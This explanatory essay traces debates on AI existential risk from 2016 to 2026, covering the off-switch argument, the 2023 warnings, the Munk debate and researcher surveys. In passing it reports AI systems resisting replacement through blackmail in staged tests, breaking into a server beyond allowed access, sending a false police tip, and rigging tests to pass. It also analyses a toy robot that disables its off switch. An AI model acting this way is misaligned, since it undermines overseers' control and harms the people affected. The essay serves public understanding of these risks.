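Much of the paper is about why all five are harder to fix than they sound. The designer could deduct points for breaking the vase, for example, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. So the designer might penalize change in general, by measuring how much the room differs from its initial state. The robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes that people make.

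A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. But doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when the robot is halfway across the room with a heavy box. The designer could instead penalize the robot for having influence over its surroundings, using a standard measure of how much information its actions carry about what happens next. But this measure ignores how large the effects are, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit because it can only be pressed or not pressed.

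Worried researchers could now study all five problems through experiments on existing systems. This did not settle whether Bostrom was right, since a person can work on reward hacking and still think that loss of control will never happen. Amodei and colleagues said only that they expected the problems to matter more as machines acted with more autonomy and in more complicated settings.

That expectation has held up well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's categories to sort accidents, and the coding model that rigs its program to pass a test is a clear example of reward hacking. The Philadelphia tip resembles the vase example because Anthropic's list of prohibitions did not cover it.

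### The hundred-year study and Etzioni's poll

Horvitz had also started the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* at Stanford University to assess the field periodically for a century. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out in September 2016. Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind." They reasoned that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to do so soon. They wanted governments to acquire technical expertise and to fund more research on fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society.

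The word "imminent" limits the finding considerably. In an MIT Technology Review article reposted by the website gotcha!, Russell said he agreed with the finding but questioned whether the report was too rosy. Tegmark thought the panel had too hastily dismissed the risk from unforeseen technological shifts. The study's third report appeared in November 2026, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes its subject as a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance." However, the new report does not simply reverse the earlier finding. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, its verdict on the economics is that AI "is not yet paying its way."

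Etzioni, who had served on the 2016 panel, published a poll in the same month. In March the AAAI had sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, an honour for people with long and significant records in the field. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty replied, or 41 percent, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

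| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 74 of the 80 as agreeing with him. The headline of his MIT Technology Review article said that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

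The poll had asked researchers when they expected superintelligence, not whether it worried them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell made this point that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who answered "more than 25 years" might be very worried or not worried at all. Russell was worried, and he had chosen that answer himself when he took the poll. Bostrom was worried too, though he thought superintelligence would probably come later than the researchers in his own survey expected, and his book disclaimed any prediction that a breakthrough was near. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should also ignore climate change when its worst effects are decades away. They added that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

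They were plainly right on the main point, but the poll still has some value. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" gave a reason not to worry about superintelligence, and they were a substantial minority, a quarter of a distinguished group. Timing also affects how much to spend now, even if it cannot show that the risk is imaginary.

Dafoe and Russell's argument also had weak spots. They cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad outcome. But that figure combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe," and many people who expect some harm do not expect extinction. Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine," less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a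 great expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts can also expect a technology too soon. In 1965 Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

In a friendly reply, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the rest, he wrote, "time will tell." Little can be judged so far, because the Fellows' ten-year window closed only in March 2026 and the 25-year window runs to 2041. Surveys by the research group AI Impacts in 2016 and 2022 were a better measure of worry, because they asked researchers directly how good or bad the outcome would be.

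### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico meeting with one at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The participants drew up 23 principles, which researchers and others could sign. Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deal with matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety.

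The last five concern the longer term and go well beyond the 2015 letter. Under one, systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number must be subject to "strict safety and control measures." Under another, catastrophic and existential risks must be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact." A third is that, because there is no consensus about how capable AI might become, people should avoid strong assumptions about its upper limits. This applies equally to the quarter of Etzioni's Fellows who said "never" and to anyone certain that superintelligence is coming.

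About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles, which had no means of enforcement. A signatory who thought the expected impact was close to zero could comply while doing almost nothing. Nine years later, company chiefs were still signing voluntary agreements at the White House.

### Fetching the coffee

By 2019 LeCun and Russell, who had both signed the 2015 letter, were publicly disagreeing about its implications. Russell's new book, *Human Compatible*, argued that the usual way of building AI was unsafe. In September *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun and Zador wrote that humans have that drive because they evolved as social primates. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance.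 AI did not evolve by natural selection, they argued, so it has no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

The argument continued on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a model that lists situations, the actions available in each, the chances of what happens next and the rewards. In his example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off before it arrives, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

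Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and *p* is the chance that the person switches the robot off. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is one in a million. The robot needs no survival instinct, hatred or wish for power to make this choice. Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation."

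Zador objected that the robot's choice was optimal only because Russell had assumed that pressing the button had no downside. In the real world, he said, attacking people is risky because they fight back. In Russell's model, if pressing the button brings a chance *r* of losing the coffee anyway, the robot should press it only when *r* is smaller than *p*. LeCun similarly proposed adding a penalty for harming people to the robot's objective. If the penalty is larger than *p*, the robot will leave the person alone. He said nobody would leave out this safeguard, just as no carmaker would leave out the brakes.

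Both changes work for the button. But Zador also remarked that a powerful enough robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch, which supported Russell's argument more than his own. A penalty for injuring people would not discourage the robot from doing this, because a forcefield stops people from turning the machine off without injuring anyone. Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Richard Mallah, another AI researcher, added that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective.

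LeCun had further lines of defence:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on. This is true of a single cup, but much less use for a machine whose job is to run a company or a power grid, which never ends.
2. Designers can add new terms to the objective when they see bad behaviour, as societies do with laws. This is sound as long as the machine allows it, and Omohundro had argued that a machine would protect the objective it already has. LeCun answered that we can alter a machine's firmware, which we cannot do to a person.
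3. Machines are vulnerable to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a human and can still kill one.
4. A second machine, built only to stop the rogue one, would win with equal computing power, because specialists beat generalists. Somebody must still give the guardian the right objective.

When others called safeguards obvious, Russell replied that people constantly leave them out. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell cited this as a case of Facebook giving the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, although LeCun thought only extremely stupid people would do that with a powerful machine. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in it, since side effects had appeared and people had corrected them. Both accounts were accurate, and the case shows that capable engineers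 do choose bad objectives and that they can change them when the software does nothing to prevent it.

Russell's mathematics is correct, but its importance depends on whether future machines will resemble the toy model. They would have to pursue a fixed objective, understand that people can switch them off, and have some way to interfere with the shutdown. LeCun's case depends on designers noticing a bad objective in time and still being able to correct the machine, as he acknowledged. He wrote that he and Russell perhaps agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective, and that objectives must therefore be open to change. They differed over the risk of accidentally building a powerful system whose objective nobody could modify.

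LeCun was right in 2019 that almost no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Neither is true today. Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a tool, broke into a server to run its own commands, which is roughly what LeCun had described as missing. In Anthropic's staged blackmail tests, some models acted against a person who planned to replace them, which comes closer still to Russell's coffee robot. But today's models learn from human writing and feedback and do not have one fixed objective like Russell's robot, so these cases do not simply prove Russell right.

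Researchers later tried to extend the mathematics beyond a toy model by proving theorems meant to show that many kinds of agent would tend to seek power. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Some people inside the safety community also had doubts. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that he wanted the arguments "much more well analysed" before people treated AI as the most important problem by a large margin.

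Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most respected researchers in the field, moderated the Facebook exchange and took a position between the two sides. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He worried that as machines and companies grew more powerful, their mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react. He wrote that machines that powerful were "not for tomorrow," but he supported more research and thought it was not too early to start.

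## 2023: leading AI scientists change their minds in public

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Such a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, then learns to answer questions through further training. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, as Lambert recounts in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* (2023). In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4.

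By that spring, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were warning the public about their own field. Bengio had taken part in the Facebook debate in 2019, and Hinton worked at the University of Toronto and at Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, thought they were wrong.

### Bengio's timelines

Bengio had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it was published and had followed its argument, but he still thought AI research was on a good course. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023, he recalls that human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away." He also assumed that it would work so differently from anything in his laboratory that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. Andrew Ng had made roughly the same argument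 when he compared such concerns to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more struck by how well it handled language, which neither he nor many of his colleagues had expected. GPT-4 was also better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. OpenAI had probably achieved this without any new principle, just with more computing power and more or better data. Bengio had been working for over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now estimated with 90 percent confidence that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

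All of this is evidence about how soon human-level AI might arrive. ChatGPT did not show that a machine would resist correction, and Bengio does not claim that it did. His other conclusion, that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable, came from reading more about AI safety. So somebody who had rejected Russell's argument in 2019 had no new reason to accept it in 2023, but had less time to find out whether it was right. The shorter timeline does, however, weaken the Mars argument, because if human-level AI is coming soon, it will probably resemble existing systems, which researchers can experiment on.

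Bengio found it painful to think that his life's work might do great harm. He suspects that researchers favor reassuring arguments to avoid that pain, and says his own thinking is probably biased too. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and Lambert repeated the claim, but Bengio says he never told anyone that.

### Hinton on minds that copy each other

Hinton had also thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer" away, as he told The New York Times in a remark quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*. He explained why he had changed his mind in an interview on 9 May, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). For some 50 years he had assumed that AI would get better by becoming more like the brain, but he now suspected that it already learned better than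 the brain does.

Hinton was surprised that PaLM, a Google chatbot, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long used as a test of understanding. He was also surprised that ChatGPT, with about a trillion connections in its network compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, held thousands of times more common knowledge than any person. He took this to mean that it had a better way of getting information into its connections.

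His main argument was that copies of a model can share what they learn more easily than people can. A model stores what it has learned as numbers, called weights, which set the strength of its connections. A company can put the same weights on 10,000 machines and give each machine different data to learn from. The copies then share their changes to the weights, so every copy benefits from all the data. People can't do this because no two brains are wired alike, so they have to put what they know into sentences, which the listener may misunderstand.

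Computers can exchange information far faster than people can. Bengio, who found the argument persuasive, puts human speech at 39 bits a second. If a model had a trillion weights of 16 bits each, reading them aloud at that rate would take about 13,000 years, while a connection carrying a trillion bits a second would transfer them in 16 seconds.

This explains well how a machine can take in more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it weakens Hinton's point about the number of connections. If ChatGPT held thousands of times more knowledge because it was trained on thousands of times more text, its learning method need not be better than the brain's. A child still learns to talk from far fewer words.

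A well-informed machine also wouldn't necessarily try to take over. When Lambert suggested that Hinton was crediting the models with motives nobody knew they had, Hinton agreed that their motives were unknown, if they had any. But he expected them to seek more control to achieve the goals that people set them, which is Omohundro's argument from 2007. When Lambert asked whether people couldn't just turn such a machine off, Hinton said he thought they would be "completely dependent on it by then."

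Hinton, like Bengio, had mainly changed his estimate of how soon advanced AI would arrive. In 2015 he had already said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he didn't expect AI to match the brain before 2070. Asked why that hadn't alarmed him at the time, he said that people care more about what will happen in their children's lifetime.

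It is hard to tell how likely he thought disaster was. In February he emailed his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse that there was a good chance of humanity ending within 20 years. On PBS in May he said it was foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic. Three weeks later he told Lambert, "My intuition is: we're toast," but said in the same conversation that he wasn't confident of any of his conclusions.

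### The pause letter

In late March the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 letter had asked only for research, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

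The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stress that other AI research could continue during the pause and that existing products could stay on the market.

The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the language-model critic Gary Marcus and three researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind, according to The Decoder. The list eventually reached 31,810 names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, some early signatures were fake, including those in the names of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute then began checking each one.

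No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced a new AI company in July, before the six months were up. Nobody could have verified the limit without a way to measure it, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4."

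Hinton had not signed. He told PBS that the request was "completely unrealistic," because AI would be too useful in medicine, solar energy and weather forecasting for anyone to stop it. He conceded that it might have been a sensible way to get media attention, and it did get a great deal. Governments were paying attention too. By June the British government had committed £100 million to an AI safety taskforce, and in November it held an international summit at Bletchley Park.

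### Hinton leaves Google

The New York Times broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May, though Lambert dates the resignation to 31 March. On the day of the report, Hinton said that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider Google's interests, and that he was not protesting against the company. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* quotes him as saying that Google had "acted very responsibly." He later told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had timed his exit so that he could speak freely to the Times.

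So his interviews are better evidence of alarm than his resignation, which is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. In June 2026 he was still saying that machines much smarter than people would arrive soon (Lichtenberg 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*).

In 2023, Hinton wanted more money and effort to go into addressing the dangers of AI. He roughly estimated that 99 percent of spending went to developing AI and 1 percent to its dangers, and he thought the split should be closer to half and half. He expected researchers inside the companies to do most of the work on control, by running many small experiments as they built the systems, and he didn't think the problem should be left to philosophers.

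### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories said that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the "risk of extinction from AI," just as it should for pandemics and nuclear war.

More than 350 people signed at first, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton and Bengio, along with both authors of the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology. Meta's leaders did not sign. This time the organizers confirmed each name by email or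 in person.

The organizers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might "open up discussion." To get so many people to agree, they left out everything the signatories were likely to dispute, including how probable extinction was, when it might happen, what would cause it and what anyone should do.

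A signature therefore shows agreement with that one sentence and very little else. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign honestly, since even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is enough to make the risk a priority. Some signatories might not have been worried about unintended harm at all, because extinction "from AI" could also mean a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus. When Bengio explains why he signed the March letter, he writes at least as much about people abusing the technology as about losing control of it.

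The signatories did not agree on a remedy either. Bengio had asked for a pause that Hinton thought impossible, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were running companies that kept building more powerful models. At the start of May, O'Brien (2023) had already noted in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that the scientists issuing warnings disagreed with one another.

The May 2023 list of signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. After that, critics could no longer object, as they could in 2015, that the famous people worrying about AI, such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, were not AI researchers. But the list does not show how many researchers read the statement and decided not to sign.

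### Overblown fears and convenient rules

LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He gave his reasons that June in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site. Making AI safe was an engineering problem, he said, but nobody could solve it yet because nobody had invented the kind of machine that would reach human-level intelligence, and he compared the task to making turbojets safe in 1930.

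Engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes, which only works when people survive the failures and can learn from them. LeCun thought this would also be true of AI, because superintelligence would arrive gradually rather than on the day somebody switched on a machine. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them on isolated computers and improve them over time. His case depends more on this gradual progress than on the comparison with turbojets. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same question of speed in 2008.

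He was also confident that if nobody could build AI to be safe, "we're just not going to build it." He cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers proposed in the 1950s, which never went into use because they were too dangerous. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told The Hub that commercial pressure had already led AI companies to ignore the old advice not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to write code.

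In the same interview, LeCun conceded that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so even if scaled up to human level. He wasn't worried, because he didn't think scaling would get them that far, and he bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could plan. The bet runs until June 2028, but in late 2026 large language models are still the basis of the leading systems, so his prediction looks much weaker than it did.

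Ng's objection was simpler. In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Ng (2023) wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI posed any meaningful risk of extinction. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning's view that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community was building useful software and did not share these fears. Ng promised to keep an open mind, and he talked to Hinton that month. According to Analytics India Magazine, they agreed that AI researchers needed to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had.

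By October Ng was blaming business interests. He said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want open-source rivals (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His suspicion was reasonable, because rules that only a rich company can afford to follow do protect rich companies. But it doesn't explain the warnings from Hinton, who no longer worked for Google, or Bengio, who was a university professor. LeCun's employer, Meta, had interests too, since it gave its own models away. Musk replied to Ng that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars and "not some startup in a garage."

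### Harm that AI already does

The March letter cited a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, to support its claim that AI posed profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, objected strongly on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, arguing that "hypothetical risks" were drawing attention away from harm that AI companies were already doing to people. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's four authors, told Reuters that ignoring such harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

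Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of these harms. Its signatories asked about machine-made propaganda and job losses, and called for watermarks, which Gebru and colleagues welcomed. But the letter contains nothing about the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs, or the artists whose work companies take without paying. Gebru and colleagues wanted those people, along with migrants and gig workers, to have a say in decisions about AI.

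The usual reply was that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. The Center for AI Safety's press release also called for action on the damage AI was already doing. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, recalled that he had long discussed discrimination and the concentration of power. Marcus, who had often quarrelled with Hinton, wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they now agreed both kinds of risk were serious. Hinton wanted prison sentences for people who passed off AI-made videos as real, modelled on the laws against counterfeit money. He thought international cooperation would be harder on fake videos than on superintelligence, because some politicians benefit from fakes while nobody would benefit from a machine takeover.

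This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns contradict each other. Many of the remedies also overlap, since the signatories and Gebru and her colleagues both wanted synthetic media labelled and developers held responsible for harm. It is a less complete reply to the worry about regulators' time. Ng argued that every hour regulators spent keeping AI away from nuclear weapons was taken from work on privacy, transparency or competition law, which technology companies would find less convenient. He may be right, but he offered no figures on how regulators use their time.

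Gebru and her three colleagues also objected, in a point the reply does not address, that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the product sound more capable than it is and shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. Arthur Samuel had made much the same complaint. This matters because a court has to know whom to hold liable, and Gebru and her colleagues were right that it should be the builders.

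### The Munk Debate

On 22 June the two sides met in Toronto at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is not related to the critic of the March letter.

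Bengio argued that many people would soon have access to machines smarter than themselves, and that some would give those machines harmful or careless instructions. He also repeated Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. Tegmark added that companies and armies that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that didn't, until people no longer controlled much, and that this could happen without malice or a faulty goal.

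Melanie Mitchell thought the public was hearing exaggerated stories. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to get past a test designed to keep out robots. She found that a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in, and that the model couldn't access the web. She was right about that story, but her broader claim that these systems are tools with no agency of their own has held up less well, since models now act on the web by themselves and one of them has sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. She also argued that society has many layers of protection against sudden shocks, and the events of 2026 don't refute that.

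| Vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

The organizers declared LeCun and Melanie Mitchell the winners because Munk Debates scores the swing in votes rather than the majority (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). The swing was three points, which could easily be noise. The voting system had broken down at the end, so people voted later by email, and nobody knows how many did, as Karl von Wendt notes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. More of the audience may have changed their opinion than the 3 percent Munk Debates (2023) reported, since people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out. Before the debate, 92 percent had said they were willing to change their minds.

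Like the May statement, the motion gave no probability. In *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thought it worth asking whether the chance was closer to 10 percent or vanishingly small, but he doubted that this question was central to Melanie Mitchell's position. He suspected that the disagreement was partly political, because championing a cause also raises the status of the people behind it. Among the other debaters, LeCun likened the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million and the risk from AI above 10 percent. Von Wendt first attributed an estimate of 10 to 50 percent to Bengio, who wrote in to correct him. Bengio said the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers.

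## What surveys of AI researchers found, 2016 to 2026

The people who signed the 2023 statements, sat in the Munk audience or raised a hand at a workshop all chose to take part, so their views may not represent those of AI researchers in general. Finding out what researchers in general think requires surveying thousands of them, most of whom have never signed such a statement, and getting enough replies.

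Two teams have surveyed AI researchers on a large scale, and their best-known results seem to conflict. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, found that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or something about as bad. A team at University College London (UCL) found that only 3 percent of researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation titled its account of the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

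### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts first ran its survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had recently published in certain leading conferences and journals and whose address they could find, about 20,000 people in 2023.

| Year | Authors invited from | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
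|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

For the last column, respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The example given of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction.

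In 2023 the team also asked about extinction directly. Each person got one of three wordings at random:

- **General:** how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."
- **With a time limit:** how likely this is within the next 100 years.
- **Loss of control:** how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause such an outcome.

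The median answer was 5 percent for the general question, 5 percent for the one with a time limit and 10 percent for the one about loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

These medians cannot all be right. AI could cause extinction through misuse as well as through loss of control, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different researchers answered each version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Those who read about a specific cause gave higher estimates than those who did not, probably because a disaster is easier to imagine once someone has described how it would happen.

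In 2023, 68.3 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent (about a third of all respondents) still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

Researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive became much earlier after ChatGPT's release. In 2022 the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Bengio and Hinton had also changed their minds mostly about timing.

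Grace ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. When she answered critics of her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she described those results as "coming soon", so the dispute below is about the 2023 figures.

### Why the mean is three times the median

On the general extinction question, the median answer was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their average. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, while very low answers cannot lower it as much because no answer can be below zero.

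Suppose ten researchers gave answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The mean is 16.4 percent, and four of the ten researchers gave at least 10 percent. All three figures are close to the real ones. If the highest answer fell from 80 to 20 percent, the mean would drop to 10.4 percent and the median would not change.

A journalist can honestly report either the median, 5 percent, or the mean, 16 percent. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean makes sense if each of the ten is equally likely to have judged the risk correctly, because a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 80 percent is serious on its own. That is a big assumption, though, when nobody can tell which of the ten is the better judge. Neither average shows how far apart the answers are, which is their most striking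 feature.

### What one thing worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at UCL argue that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake because it treats them as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

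The survey team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. The team invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and sent two reminders. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and produced 4,260 usable responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations.

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand into 51 categories and could put one answer into as many as three. These are some of the results:

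| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| People using AI to do harm on purpose | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Errors and unreliable performance | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

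Three percent were most worried about existential risk, but even the most common worry reached only about 11 percent. The 3 percent figure also depends on how the team divided the categories. It separated existential risk from the problem of controlling AI, which for Bengio or Hinton are largely the same worry. Together the two categories come to at most 7 percent, about the same share as were most worried about jobs.

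Unintended harm in the broader sense was an even more common answer. It includes bias, unreliable performance and poor alignment, in which an AI system does something its makers did not want. Together these account for up to 12.5 percent of the answers, slightly more than deliberate harm, though the exact total is uncertain because some answers may fall into more than one category. Researchers who worry about AI causing harm by accident are therefore not a fringe, even though few of them put extinction first.

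O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how AI's risks compare with its benefits. Eighty-seven percent said that the benefits outweighed the risks or that the two were balanced, and 9 percent said that the risks were greater. Because the 87 percent combines two answers, the share who thought the benefits were greater is smaller than that figure.

### How both results can be true

A researcher might think there is a 60 percent chance that AI will put millions of people out of work within ten years, and a 5 percent chance that it will eventually cause human extinction. She would answer "jobs" if UCL asked for her greatest worry, and "5 percent" if AI Impacts asked for the chance of extinction. If every AI researcher agreed with her, UCL would report that nobody put existential risk first, and AI Impacts would report a median extinction risk of 5 percent.

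The two figures also measure different things. UCL's 3 percent is a share of respondents, and the 5 percent from AI Impacts is the median probability that respondents gave, so their sizes can't be compared.

The difference matters because people don't worry about things in proportion to how likely or how terrible they are. Most homeowners would name the mortgage or the roof as their greatest worry, not a fire, but they still buy fire insurance. Some AI researchers seem to treat even their own forecasts this way. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who expect machines to overtake people in all mental work before long but carry on much as they always have.

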